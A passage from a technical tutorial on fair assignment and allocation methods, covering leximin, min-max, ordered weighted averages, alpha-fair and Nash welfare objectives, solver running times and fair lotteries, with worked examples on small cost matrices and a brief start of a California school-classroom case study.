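1. The threshold method shows that the lowest possible worst entry is 9, so delete all pairs that cost 10. Count 1 for each pair that costs 9 and 0 for each cheaper pair. The lowest possible count is 1, because agent 1 has no item cheaper than 9. Nobody else may then bear a 9, so delete agent 3's pairs with items 2 and 4.
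2. Item 5 now costs at least 4 to anyone who can take it, and agents 2 to 5 can all stay at 4 or below. Delete their more expensive pairs and count the 4s. The lowest possible count is again 1, and item 5 already accounts for it. Delete the other two pairs that cost 4, which are agent 2 with item 2 and agent 3 with item 1.
3. Agent 3 must now take item 3 at a cost of 2, agent 2 takes item 1 at a cost of 1, and agent 1 takes item 4. Agents 4 and 5 can split items 2 and 5 either way round, and one of them bears 4 and the other 1.

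Both assignments have the sorted vector (9, 4, 2, 1, 1).

A program can find the pairs to delete from the dual solution, the same kind of numbers that confirmed the min-sum total of 14 in the first matrix. In step 1, agent 1 has the number 1 and everything else has 0. In step 2, only item 5 has the number 1. As before, a best assignment can use only pairs whose cost equals the sum of the agent's and item's numbers, so the program can delete every other pair. The remaining pairs again form an ordinary assignment problem. The planner can also use the numbers to explain to the people affected that agent 1 bears at least 9 in any assignment and that somebody has to take item 5.

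*Lexicographic bottleneck combinatorial problems* (1998) develops this approach for paths and matchings as well as assignments. One version needs at most n rounds, or fewer if the matrix contains fewer than n different costs. Another solves the assignment problem in O(m²) time, where m is the number of permitted pairs. If every agent may take every item, m equals n² and the bound becomes O(n⁴), the same bound that Khoo and colleagues give for existing methods. But if 1,000 agents can take only ten items each, m² is 10^8 instead of 10^12. Leaving impossible pairs out of the problem is therefore better than giving them a very high cost.

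### A greedy shortcut and when it is safe

A simpler procedure is to solve the min-max problem, fix the pair with the largest cost, remove that agent and item, and repeat with the rest. Khoo and colleagues reduce its running time to O(n³) by reusing work from one round to the next. Their version also lets mobile robots divide up a set of destinations without a central computer.

The shortcut can miss the leximin solution when several pairs could be the worst. In the first Golden–Perny matrix, suppose again that agent 3 may not take item 1, so that the lowest possible worst entry is 5. If the solver returns (4, 1, 5, 3, 1), the shortcut fixes agent 3 on item 5, and agent 1's entry is then at least 4. The shortcut therefore misses the leximin solution (5, 3, 2, 3, 3), in which agent 1 has the 5 and the second-worst entry is 3.

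Fixing a pair is safe if deleting it would raise the lowest possible worst cost, because every min-max assignment must then include it. Khoo and colleagues call the size of this increase the pair's "price of absence". In the original matrix, the pair of agent 1 and item 3 has a price of absence of 1, because without it agent 1's cost would be at least 5.

If all the costs in the matrix are different, only one pair can have the worst cost, so the shortcut always finds the leximin solution. Measured distances or times are often all different, but ratings from 1 to 5 almost always contain repeats.

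### Divisible items: raise everyone, then freeze

When agents can share items, an agent's satisfaction can take any value in a range, and there is no list of costs to work through. The usual method raises everyone's satisfaction together:

1. Find the highest level t that all agents can reach at once.
2. For each agent at t, test whether that agent could rise above t while everyone else stays at t or higher. Freeze the agents who could not.
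3. Raise the remaining agents together as far as possible without lowering the frozen ones. Repeat the test, and continue until every agent is frozen.

If satisfaction and the constraints are linear, every step is a linear program. In the earlier electricity example, the first round freezes households 2 and 3 at one half, because either can gain only if the other loses. The second round raises household 1 to a full share.

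Each round freezes at least one agent if the problem is convex. If every agent could separately rise above t while the others stayed at t or higher, the average of those solutions would also be feasible and would put everyone above t. This is impossible because t is the highest common level. A similar argument shows that all leximin solutions of a convex problem give each agent the same satisfaction, so the planner never has to decide who gets which place in a tie like the one between agents 4 and 5 above.

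The tests in step 2 add many linear programs, but the solver's dual values can replace them. An agent's dual value measures how much the common level would rise if the planner relaxed the requirement for that agent. If it is positive, the agent cannot rise and the program can freeze them. Ogryczak and colleagues explain that the dual values of the unfrozen agents add up to 1, so at least one of them is positive in every round. (A value of zero does not prove that an agent can rise, but a later round will catch any agent who cannot.)

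They applied this version to a communication network with 16 nodes, in which all 120 pairs of nodes shared the capacity. It finished in 12 rounds and 0.2 seconds of processor time on an ordinary PC of the period. The first round froze 63 pairs at 5.286 units of traffic each, and the last froze one pair at 82.145. Plain max-min would have allowed all 120 pairs to stay at 5.286.

### Why freezing fails with indivisible items

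Suppose two agents must each take one of two items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 1 |

The only two assignments have dissatisfaction vectors (4, 1) and (3, 4). Both have a worst entry of 4, and leximin chooses (4, 1).

A min-max solver may return (3, 4). If the program then freezes agent 2 at 4, the best it can do for agent 1 is 3, and it misses the solution (4, 1). The test in step 2 doesn't help, because each agent can get below 4 in one of the two assignments. The program should therefore freeze neither, yet they cannot both get below 4 in the same assignment. The averaging argument would need an assignment with costs (3.5, 2.5), which does not exist. Ogryczak and colleagues use a similar pair of solutions to show that the method works only for convex problems.

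The program could try freezing the agents in every possible order. Ehrgott's *Lexicographic Max-Ordering* gives an algorithm of this type for problems in which each entry is itself a maximum. With Q entries, the algorithm may have to solve Q! smaller problems, or about 3.6 million for ten entries.

A better remedy is to fix how many agents are at each level without fixing which ones. Bouveret and Lemaitre's algorithm, restated for costs, finds the lowest level that all n agents can stay within, then the lowest that at least n − 1 can stay within, and so on. In the two-agent example, both agents can stay within 4 and at least one can stay within 1, which gives (4, 1). An integer program for this method needs a yes-or-no variable for each agent in each round after the first, to record whether that agent may exceed the new level.

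### Minimising the sum of the k worst entries

*On Direct Methods for Lexicographic Min-Max Optimization* (Ogryczak and Śliwiński, 2006) gives a method that avoids these additional yes-or-no variables. The method minimises the worst entry, then the sum of the two worst entries without increasing the worst, then the sum of the three worst, and so on until the sum includes everyone. The first k − 1 rounds settle the k − 1 worst entries, so minimising the sum of the k worst is the same as minimising the k-th worst.

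In the two-agent example, the sums are 4 and 5 for the vector (4, 1), and 4 and 7 for (3, 4), so the second round selects (4, 1). These are the sums for the second Golden–Perny matrix:

| Solution | Worst | Two worst | Three worst | Four worst | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 9 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| Min-max, as Golden and Perny give it | 9 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 23 |
| Min-sum | 10 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

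The first round excludes the min-sum solution, even though it has the smallest sum in every later column. Golden and Perny's min-max solution drops out in the third round.

The k-th largest entry is controlled by minimising the sum of the k largest entries, because the sum has a simpler mathematical form. This sum is the largest total of any k agents, so the program can keep it below a limit by requiring the total of every group of k agents to stay below that limit. Each requirement is linear, but there are far too many of them, since 40 agents form about 138 billion groups of 20.

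A short linear form replaces all of these groups. Write D_j for agent j's dissatisfaction. The sum of the k worst entries is the smallest possible value of

k t + Σ_j d_j

subject to d_j ≥ D_j − t and d_j ≥ 0 for every agent j

Here t is a level that the solver chooses, and d_j is the amount by which agent j exceeds it. For the vector (9, 1, 2, 1, 4) and k = 2, setting t = 4 leaves only agent 1 above the level, by 5. The expression equals 2 × 4 + 5 = 13, which is the sum of 9 and 4. Setting t at 5 or at 1 gives 14. Raising t by one unit adds k to the expression and subtracts one for each agent above t, so this lowers the expression only while more than k agents are above t.

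Each round adds its own t and d_j variables and keeps those from earlier rounds. With 40 agents, the last round has 1,640 additional variables and 1,600 constraints linking them to the agents' dissatisfaction. These variables can be fractional, but the assignment variables must still be whole numbers, so each round is an integer program. For jobs on machines, the first round is the makespan program of the previous section. The method also works for divisible items, but freezing is usually faster for them because one round often fixes the dissatisfaction of several agents.

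A planner can save time by using only some values of k. Using just k = 1 and k = n gives the min-max solution with the smallest total dissatisfaction.

If the entries can take only a few values, the program can work through those values instead of the entries. Suppose 500 employees each work between zero and six shifts. The program first minimises the total number of shifts worked beyond five per employee, then the total beyond four, and so on down to zero. This takes 6 rounds instead of 500.

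The sums can also be used to check a leximin result that someone else has computed. For each k, a solver tests whether the sum of the k worst entries could be lower than reported without any sum of fewer entries exceeding its reported value. If this is impossible for every k, the result is leximin. The n tests are independent, so they can run in parallel.

### When the solver is only approximate

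All these methods assume that the solver finds the exact optimum in every round. In practice, solvers round numbers and often stop early. *Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) shows how a small error can upset the freezing method even in a convex problem.

Two agents share one unit of a divisible good, so x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, and the leximin solution gives them 0.5 each. Suppose the solver reports 0.49 as the highest common level. Either agent could then rise to 0.51 while the other keeps 0.49, so the program freezes neither and may never stop. It could instead freeze agents who can rise only slightly, but the result would then not be guaranteed to be close to leximin.

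The method based on sums always stops after n rounds. To judge how good its result is, Hartman and colleagues first had to define what it means to be close to leximin. Requiring only a fixed fraction of each sorted satisfaction in the leximin solution can admit very poor solutions. For example, if the leximin satisfactions are (1, 2, 3), requiring 90% of each would admit (0.9, 1.8, 2.7). But once the worst-off agent may have 0.9, a much better solution such as (0.9, 1000, 1000) may be available.

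A solution can be defined as leximin within a factor α if no feasible alternative has more than 1/α times as much at one position in the sorted vector and at least as much at every earlier position. With α = 0.9, the alternative (0.9, 1000, 1000) rules out (0.9, 1.8, 2.7). It does not rule out (1, 2, 3), because that solution has more at the first position.

They prove that if the solver achieves at least a fraction α of the optimum in each round, the final solution is leximin within a factor of

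α² / (1 − α + α²)

This is about 0.99 for α = 0.99, about 0.89 for α = 0.9 and one third for α = 0.5, regardless of the number of agents. If the solver's only error is a fixed amount ε, the result is leximin to within ε, so small rounding errors do not build up from round to round.

The factor must be somewhat worse than α. Suppose agent 1 can have at most 100 and the two agents together at most 200. A solver with α = 0.9 may return 90 in the first round, although the optimum is 100. In the second round, the sum could exceed this 90 by 110, but the solver may return an excess of only 99. The total is then 189, with 94.5 for each agent. Giving the agents 94.5 and 105.5 is also feasible, and 105.5 is more than 94.5 / 0.9 = 105. The result is therefore not leximin within a factor of 0.9, though it is within 0.895, which is slightly better than the guarantee.

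Planners who use an integer-programming solver need to remember that α applies to the entry added in each round, not to the whole sum. If 20 agents have satisfactions of about 50 each, a solver that stops within 1% of their sum may be off by 10, which is 20% of the new entry.

The approximate solver must also handle the constraints from earlier rounds. The Santa Claus algorithms of the previous section were not designed for this, and Hartman and colleagues leave open whether anyone can extend them. The task is easier if the planner can choose among assignments at random. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2024) shows that an approximate min-sum solver is then enough to approximate leximin with the same approximation factor.

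### Running times

In an early comparison from 2006, Bouveret and Lemaitre tested exact methods for indivisible items using Choco, a general constraint-programming tool. They generated 60 problems based on auctions, in which 5 to 30 agents bid on bundles from up to 200 objects, and allowed ten minutes for each.

| Method | Problems solved out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Counting the agents who reach each level | 46 |
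| Sorting the vector inside the program | 41 |
| Asking repeatedly for a leximin-better solution | 31 |
| An earlier algorithm by Dubois and Fortemps | 2 |
| Maximising the total, for comparison | 28 |

The last row is surprising because maximising the total is usually the easier problem. Bouveret and Lemaitre note that specialised programs for the total are far faster than their general model, and that the results depend on how they implemented each method. The times are now twenty years old and mainly of historical interest.

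*Continuity-First Lexicographic Optimization for Home-Care Resource Allocation* (2026) compares a lexicographic objective with a single weighted one on 48 planning problems, using a solver for logical constraints. The solver settled all 48 with the lexicographic objective but ran out of time on two with the weighted one. Its median time was over 90 seconds with the lexicographic objective, compared with about 30 with the weighted one. This is only indirect evidence about leximin, because the lexicographic objective in the paper ranks fixed criteria instead of sorted dissatisfactions.

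Śliwiński (2024), in *Efficient Approximation Methods for Lexicographic Max-Min Optimization*, timed the method based on sums directly. The task was to share bandwidth fairly among 30 or 50 services on six networks, with a single path for each service. The table gives the range of average times over the six networks:

| Version | 30 services | 50 services |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, with every k | 2.2–8.0 seconds | 154–235 seconds |
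| Every second k, and the last | 0.6–1.9 seconds | 22.5–55 seconds |
| Simple limits in place of earlier rounds | 0.3–0.8 seconds | 1.3–5.4 seconds |

Śliwiński used CPLEX 12.1, an old version of a commercial solver, so a current one should be faster. The growth in running time is more worrying than the times themselves, because the exact method took 20 to 96 times as long with 50 services as with 30.

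The fastest version discards the variables of earlier rounds and instead sets a minimum bandwidth for each service, based on the solution so far. These minimums partly fix which services are worst off, so this version can miss the leximin solution for the same reason as freezing. In these experiments, the worst-off tenth of services received the same total as in the exact solution, to within rounding, and the worst-off half received at most 0.8% less.

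## Objectives between the total and the worst case

Leximin can require solving as many integer programs as there are agents, and it may impose large losses on four agents to spare a fifth a single unit. Min-sum takes less computation but can leave one agent very badly off. Intermediate objectives give worse-off agents extra weight without giving them absolute priority. Some base the weight on an agent's position in the sorted vector, others on the size of the agent's dissatisfaction.

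### Transfers and Lorenz dominance

For costs, a Pigou–Dalton transfer moves dissatisfaction from a worse-off agent to a better-off one without changing the total. If the two agents have costs a and b, with a larger than b, the transfer changes them to a − e and b + e for some e between 0 and a − b. An objective respects transfers if every such change improves its value.

In the first Golden–Perny matrix, a single transfer of 3 units from agent 1 to agent 3 turns one min-sum assignment, (7, 1, 2, 3, 1), into the other, (4, 1, 5, 3, 1). Any objective that respects transfers therefore ranks the second assignment as better.

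Transfers alone cannot rank assignments with different totals. Generalised Lorenz dominance also counts reductions in individual costs as improvements. Assignment A dominates assignment B if, for every k, the sum of the k worst entries is no larger under A than under B, and for some k it is smaller. This holds exactly when a series of transfers and cost reductions leads from B to A.

| Dissatisfaction vector | Worst | Two worst | Three worst | Four worst | All five |
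|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 3, 3, 3) | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| (4, 1, 5, 3, 1) | 5 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| (7, 1, 2, 3, 1) | 7 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 14 |

The second vector dominates the third. Neither of the first two dominates the other, because the leximin vector has smaller sums on the left but a larger total. To choose between them, the planner needs to decide how much each position matters.

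### Weights for positions

An ordered weighted average (OWA) sorts the dissatisfaction vector from worst to best and adds up the entries after multiplying each by a weight:

w₁ × worst + w₂ × second-worst + … + wₙ × best

The weights never increase from one position to the next. This family includes the three main objectives:

- Equal weights give min-sum.
- A positive first weight with zeros after it gives min-max.
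- Steeply falling weights give leximin.

If five agents have whole-number costs from 0 to 10, sorted from largest to smallest, the weights 14,641, 1,331, 121, 11 and 1 are steep enough for the weighted sum to rank assignments as leximin does, because one unit at any position outweighs ten units at every later position combined.

The same average can be written as a weighted sum of the columns in the table above. The sum of the k worst entries gets the weight w_k − w_{k+1}, and the total gets wₙ. With weights 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, every column has weight 1, so the score is the sum of the row, which is 50, 53 and 56 for the three vectors. If all the column weights are positive, an assignment that Lorenz-dominates another has the better score.

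Weights that fall only once can fail to favour a more equal distribution. *LP Solvable Models for Multiagent Fair Allocation Problems* (Lesca and Perny, 2010) gives the satisfaction vectors (10, 10, 10, 40) and (10, 20, 20, 20). Both have a minimum of 10 and a total of 70, so an objective that combines only the minimum and the total scores them equally. Strictly decreasing weights favour the second.

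A well-known choice of weights comes from the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. For five agents, the weights are proportional to 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. Planners should use these weights rather than minimise the coefficient itself because, as Lesca and Perny point out, the coefficient stays the same when all outcomes change by the same proportion. In the five-agent chain, minimising it would select an assignment in which every agent bears 20, since perfect equality has a coefficient of zero.

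(*The Conference Paper Assignment Problem* (2017) uses ordered weights differently, applying them to the papers within each reviewer's bundle and then adding up the reviewers' scores.)

### Repeating the Lorenz comparison

Golden and Perny found a way to derive weights instead of choosing them. When Lorenz dominance leaves two vectors unranked, they treat the sums of the k worst entries as a new vector, sort it from largest to smallest, and take sums again. For the two undominated vectors above, this gives:

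| Round | Starting from (4, 3, 3, 3, 3) | Starting from (4, 1, 5, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 7, 10, 13, 16 | 5, 9, 12, 13, 14 |
| 2 | 16, 29, 39, 46, 50 | 14, 27, 39, 48, 53 |
| 3 | 50, 96, 135, 164, 180 | 53, 101, 140, 167, 181 |

In the third round every number on the left is smaller, and it stays smaller in all later rounds. Golden and Perny proved that repeating the comparison indefinitely amounts to an ordered weighted average with the weights

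w_k = sin((n + 1 − k)π / (2n + 1))

To see why, write the sorted vector as y₁, …, yₙ, starting with the largest entry. After one round, the k-th largest entry is y₁ + … + y_{n+1−k}. Now look for weights whose weighted sum grows by the same factor λ in every round. The entry y_i appears in the first n + 1 − i of the new entries, so the weights must satisfy

w₁ + … + w_{n+1−i} = λ w_i

Subtracting the equation for i + 1 from the equation for i gives w_{n+1−i} = λ(w_i − w_{i+1}). With θ = π/(2n + 1), the sine weights have w_{n+1−i} = sin(iθ), and a standard identity gives w_i − w_{i+1} = 2 sin(θ/2) sin(iθ). The equation therefore holds with λ = 1/(2 sin(θ/2)), which is about 3.5 for five agents. Every other pattern in the vector grows more slowly, so after many rounds each entry is almost proportional to the original weighted sum, and the vector with the lower weighted sum is eventually lower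 in every entry.

For five agents the weights are about 0.990, 0.910, 0.756, 0.541 and 0.282. They give these scores:

| Problem | Min-sum vector | Score | Leximin vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First matrix | (4, 1, 5, 3, 1) | 11.7 | (4, 3, 3, 3, 3) | 11.4 |
| | (7, 1, 2, 3, 1) | 12.0 | | |
| Second matrix | (10, 1, 2, 2, 1) | 14.1 | (9, 1, 2, 1, 4) | 14.9 |
| Chain | (10, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 12.4 | (9, 8, 8, 8, 8) | 28.8 |

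The lowest score in each problem is also the lowest of all possible assignments. The sine weights select leximin's assignment in the first matrix and min-sum's in the other two. In the second matrix, leximin lowers the worst entry by 1 but raises the second-worst by 2, and the first two weights are too similar for the decrease to outweigh the increase.

There is no ethical reason to prefer sine weights. In a group of 100, the worst-off agent gets only about 1% more weight than the tenth-worst-off, which is too little for a planner worried about a single very bad outcome. The method also depends on the entries being costs. If they are satisfactions and the sums start from the smallest, the smallest entry gains influence in every round, and repeating the process indefinitely leads to leximin.

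### Computing an ordered average

Lesca and Perny compute any ordered average with non-increasing weights in a single integer program. The program minimises a weighted sum of the linear forms k t + Σ_j d_j, one for each k, which the leximin method handles in separate rounds. If any weight were larger than the one before it, the solver could lower the objective without limit by increasing the d variables.

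In 2010 they tested the satisfaction version on random problems in which agents shared indivisible gifts worth at most 5 each, using CPLEX 12.1 on a desktop computer. The times are averages over 20 problems:

| Gifts | Agents | Max-min | Gini weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 0.56 seconds | 24.4 seconds |
| 800 | 200 | 8.5 seconds | 519 seconds |

Solvers have improved a great deal since then, so the absolute times are mainly of historical interest. The relative times may still be a useful warning, since the ordered average took about 44 times as long as max-min in the smaller problems and 61 times as long in the larger ones.

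When each agent receives one item, the min-sum, min-max and leximin problems can all be solved in polynomial time, but optimising a general ordered weighted average is NP-hard. Hastings, Oren and Reingold (2025), in *OWA for Bipartite Assignments*, give a simple exact method that works well when the weights take only a few values. They state it for satisfactions, but subtracting every cost from a large constant turns costs into satisfactions.

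The weights 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 add the worst cost to the total. To minimise this sum with an ordinary min-sum solver, the planner guesses the worst cost and adds to each pair's cost any excess over the guess. With a guess of 5, a cost of 7 becomes 9. The lowest total of these adjusted costs in the first matrix is 14, and adding the guess gives a score of 19. A wrong guess can only overstate an assignment's score, so the planner can try every cost in the matrix as the guess and keep the best result. The best assignment is (4, 1, 5, 3, 1), which scores 19, compared with 20 for the leximin solution.

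Each additional drop in the weights needs another guess. For 100 agents, one guess requires solving at most 10,000 min-sum problems, but three guesses can require solving more than 100 billion. With ratings from 1 to 5, three guesses require solving only 35 problems.

In general, the exponent in the running time grows with the number of different weights. An older abstract of *OWA for Bipartite Assignments*, still listed in a research catalogue, claims an algorithm with a fixed exponent. Hastings and colleagues have since withdrawn that claim and describe the question as open.

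The weights can also be 1 on an unbroken range of positions and 0 elsewhere, such as the middle half of the agents. A polynomial-time algorithm exists for any such range, even though the weights may rise and then fall. If the planner cares about k separate ranges of equal size, optimising the best single range comes within a factor of order log k of the optimum.

These objectives can leave an agent with almost no satisfaction. In one example with three agents and three items, maximising the median satisfaction gives satisfactions of roughly (0, 50, 50), while max-min gives all three agents 0.01. The median objective doesn't respect transfers, because it gives no weight to the worst-off agent.

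### Weights that depend on size

An ordered average looks at positions, so it gives the worst entry the same weight whether that entry is slightly worse than the next or far worse. The α-fair family instead bases the weight on each agent's level of satisfaction. For positive satisfactions u_i, *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) gives the objective to maximise as:

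Σ_i u_i^(1−α) / (1 − α) when α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

Σ_i log u_i when α = 1

At α = 0 this is the total, and as α grows it approaches max-min. At α = 1, maximising the sum of logarithms is the same as maximising the product of the satisfactions, which economists call Nash welfare after John Nash's work on bargaining. (It is also the proportional fairness for which Bertsimas and colleagues bounded the price.)

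With parameter α, a small gain to an agent with satisfaction u counts in proportion to 1/u^α. If one agent has half as much satisfaction as another, a small gain to the first counts 2^α times as much as an equal gain to the second, which is twice as much at α = 1 and four times as much at α = 2.

For costs, the planner can raise each entry to a power p of at least 1 and minimise the sum. In the first matrix, squaring the costs produces a tie at 52 between (4, 3, 3, 3, 3) and (4, 1, 5, 3, 1), and any higher power selects the leximin solution. In the second matrix, squaring is already enough to select the leximin solution, with a sum of 103 against 110 for the min-sum solution, although the sine weights favoured min-sum. This is because squaring increases the difference between 9 and 10 to 19, but the difference between 2 and 4 to only 12.

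Both families are easy to optimise when each agent receives one item. Each agent's contribution depends only on that agent's own entry, so the planner can transform every cell of the matrix and run an ordinary min-sum solver once.

Maximising Nash welfare is NP-hard when agents receive bundles, but it is much easier to approximate than maximising the smallest total. Lin and colleagues cite polynomial-time algorithms that come within a factor of about 1.45 of the best geometric mean of the agents' satisfactions. For max-min with general additive values, the guarantee was only of order √n.

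### Nash welfare needs a meaningful zero

Minimising the product of the costs would be a mistake, because a product with a fixed total is largest when the entries are equal. In the first matrix the product is 324 for (4, 3, 3, 3, 3), 60 for (4, 1, 5, 3, 1) and 42 for (7, 1, 2, 3, 1), so of these three this objective selects the one with the highest individual cost. Chen and Liu (2020), in *The Fairness of Leximin in Allocation of Indivisible Chores*, note that several natural ways of extending Nash welfare to chores provide no reasonable fairness guarantee.

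Subtracting costs from a constant turns them into satisfactions, but the choice of constant can change which assignment Nash welfare selects. In the chain, if satisfaction is 20 minus the cost, the product of satisfactions is 1,303,210 for the min-sum assignment and 228,096 for the leximin assignment, so Nash welfare selects the min-sum assignment. If satisfaction is 10 minus the cost, agent 1 has a satisfaction of zero under the min-sum assignment, which makes the product zero, and Nash welfare selects the leximin assignment.

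*On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* (Celine, Suksompong and Yuen, 2024) gives a similar example for goods, in which five agents can have satisfactions of (5, 1, 1, 1, 1) or (5, 0, 4, 4, 5). Nash welfare and leximin both select the first because it gives agent 2 one unit instead of none, even though its total is half as large.

If all values are whole numbers, the planner can avoid this with harmonic welfare, which counts an agent's first unit of satisfaction as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3, and so on. The second allocation then scores about 8.7 and the first about 6.3. For chores, sums of powers are simpler. Eckart and colleagues prove that with two agents, normalised costs and a power of at least 2, neither agent envies the other once one chore is set aside.

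### Scale and envy

Nash welfare's main advantage over leximin is that it does not depend on the agents' scales. Multiplying one agent's values by 4 multiplies every product by 4 and leaves the ranking unchanged. In the earlier example of ten identical items, worth 1 each to agent 1 and 4 each to agent 2, the other members of the α-fair family all react to the difference:

| Objective | Items for agent 1 | Items for agent 2 |
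|---|---|---|
| Total (α = 0) | 0 | 10 |
| α = ½ | 2 | 8 |
| Nash welfare (α = 1) | 5 | 5 |
| α = 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Leximin | 8 | 2 |

Nash welfare therefore has the same drawback as normalising. If the items are hours of heating and one flat actually warms up four times as fast as the others, that flat ends up four times as warm.

Scale also explains the difference in envy. An allocation is envy-free up to one good if any agent who envies another would stop once one good was removed from the other's bundle. Every allocation that maximises Nash welfare has this property if values are additive and some allocation gives everyone a positive value. Leximin's eight-two split does not, because agent 2 would still envy agent 1 even if agent 1 lost five items.

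In October 2026, Celine, Suksompong and Teh proved in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* that, among continuous objectives that increase with every agent's utility, only those equivalent to Nash welfare guarantee envy-freeness up to a fixed number k of goods, however large k is.

The proof needs only identical goods. When there are many of them, the guarantee forces a nearly equal split, whatever number each agent attaches to one good. An objective that always accepts this split must be indifferent when one agent's utility is multiplied by some factor and another's is divided by the same factor. It can therefore depend only on the product. (Harmonic welfare escapes the theorem because its guarantee of envy-freeness up to one good covers only whole-number values.)

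Lin and colleagues consider a stricter standard, under which envy must disappear after the removal of any good, including the least valuable. If every good is worth either 1 or k to each agent, with the same k for everyone, Nash welfare meets this standard, while leximin guarantees each agent only a fraction 1/k of what it requires. If goods can take three different values, Nash welfare cannot guarantee any fixed fraction either.

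### When every item is worth 0 or 1

The choice of objective matters much less when each agent either wants an item or does not, and an agent's satisfaction is the number of wanted items they receive. In this setting, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimal Allocations under Strongly Pigou-Dalton Criteria* that the same allocations are optimal under leximin, Nash welfare, the sum of squares and every other objective that treats agents alike and favours transfers that reduce inequality between two agents. They consider only allocations with the highest total, meaning that every item somebody wants goes to an agent who wants it. If some agent must receive nothing, Nash welfare first maximises the number of agents who receive something.

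The argument relies on chains of reallocations. Suppose agent 1 holds items a, b and c, agent 2 holds d, and agent 3 holds nothing. Agent 2 also wants c, and agent 3 wants d. Moving c to agent 2 and d to agent 3 changes the satisfactions from (3, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 1). The total is the same and the vector is more equal, so this is an improvement under every objective that respects transfers.

Such a chain improves the allocation whenever the agent at its start has at least two more items than the agent at its end. If an allocation is not leximin-optimal, the difference between it and a leximin allocation consists of chains and closed loops. Loops leave the satisfactions unchanged, so one of the chains must be improving. An allocation with no improving chain is therefore leximin-optimal, and all such allocations have the same sorted vector. They are also optimal for the other objectives, since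 any allocation with an improving chain can be made better under them.

An agent can do better in one optimal allocation than in another, but by at most one item. Zhu and colleagues find an optimal allocation in O(m²n) time for m items and n agents.

Leximin and minimising the sum of squares agree only on which allocations are best. Leximin prefers satisfactions of (2, 2, 10) to (0, 5, 9), but (0, 5, 9) has the smaller sum of squares, 106 against 108. A planner comparing two existing proposals therefore still has to choose an objective.

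With general values, moving an item can lower one agent's value by far more than it raises another's, so the argument no longer works. *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* (2023) extends the argument to some problems that mix goods and chores, in which each additional item is worth −1, 0 or a fixed positive amount c. In these problems, leximin allocations still Lorenz-dominate all others.

### Choosing the weights

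*A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) observes that it is often unclear beforehand which value of α suits the application. Planners therefore commonly solve the problem for several values and compare the results. Doing so is reasonable as long as the planner doesn't pick the value that favours a particular person.

For ordered averages, the planner can settle a few simple cases first and work backwards. Each choice between two vectors puts a limit on the weights. Someone who prefers leximin's assignment in both Golden–Perny matrices but rejects it in the chain needs weights that satisfy:

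- w₁ + w₂ > 2(w₄ + w₅), from the first matrix
- w₁ > 2w₂, from the second matrix
- w₁ < 7(w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅), from the chain

The weights 9, 4, 3, 2 and 1 meet all three conditions. *An extension of Ordered Weighted Averaging over intervals* (2024) cites a method by Baak, Goerigk and Hartisch for inferring weights from the solutions a decision-maker chose. If the number of agents may change, it is better to attach weights to shares of the group, such as the worst-off tenth, than to individual positions.

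Another approach sets a limit in ordinary units. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, describes rules that maximise the total until inequality passes a threshold, then switch to max-min. It suggests this threshold may be easier to interpret than α. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) reports versions that use leximin instead of max-min.

In the simplest version, the planner computes the min-sum total, decides how large an increase is acceptable, and runs leximin with that limit as a constraint. A limit of 3 units permits the leximin assignments in both Golden–Perny matrices, which add 2 and 1 to the total, and excludes the one in the chain, which adds 27. Most people affected by an assignment will find such a limit much easier to argue about than a list of weights.

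A report on the result should give the scale, the weights or budget, and the sorted vectors of the chosen, min-sum and leximin assignments. The score alone is of little use, since doubling every weight doubles it without changing the decision. Stating where the decision would change is more useful. In the second matrix, for example, the leximin assignment beats the min-sum one only if a unit of dissatisfaction for the worst-off agent has more than twice the weight of a unit for the second-worst-off.

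## Using lotteries and checking for misreporting

When two people want the same indivisible item, every fixed assignment leaves one of them with nothing, but a fair coin toss gives each a one-half chance of getting it. A planner can apply the worst-case objectives to such chances instead of to the final assignment.

A lottery gives each possible assignment a probability. An agent's expected satisfaction is their average satisfaction across those assignments, weighted by probability. A leximin lottery makes the smallest expected satisfaction as large as possible, then the second-smallest, and so on. If two people compete for one item that is worth 1 to each of them, the leximin lottery is a fair coin flip, which gives each an expected satisfaction of ½.

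### Fair chances and fair outcomes

The coin gives both people the same chance, but one of them still ends up with everything. A leximin lottery can even make bad outcomes more likely. In the two-agent example where the freezing method went wrong, the only assignments have costs (4, 1) and (3, 4), and leximin chooses (4, 1). A lottery that draws (4, 1) with probability p gives the agents expected costs of 3 + p and 4 − 3p. The larger of these is lowest at p = ¼, where both equal 3.25. The leximin lottery therefore has a ¾ chance of drawing (3, 4), the assignment that leximin ranks lower. The expected total cost rises from 5 to 6.5, and one agent bears a cost of 4 whichever assignment is drawn.

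This lottery is reasonable if the planner repeats the draw every week, because each agent's average dissatisfaction then settles near 3.25. It is harder to defend for a single draw with serious consequences. In that case, the planner can exclude every assignment in which any agent's dissatisfaction exceeds some limit, and randomise among the rest.

Lotteries make the computation easier in one respect: the average of two lotteries is another lottery, so the problem is convex and the freezing method works again. If each agent receives one item, the planner can compute a table of probabilities whose rows and columns each add up to 1. As Shah explains in *Fair Division 2*, the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that some lottery over ordinary assignments produces exactly those probabilities.

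### Spare classrooms in California

In May 2014, an official of a large Californian school district asked researchers in fair division for help. The state's Proposition 39 requires school buildings to be shared fairly among everyone in public education, including pupils at charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently. The law does not define "fairly". In *Leximin Allocations in the Real World*, Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah (2018) describe the lottery they designed for the district's spare classrooms.

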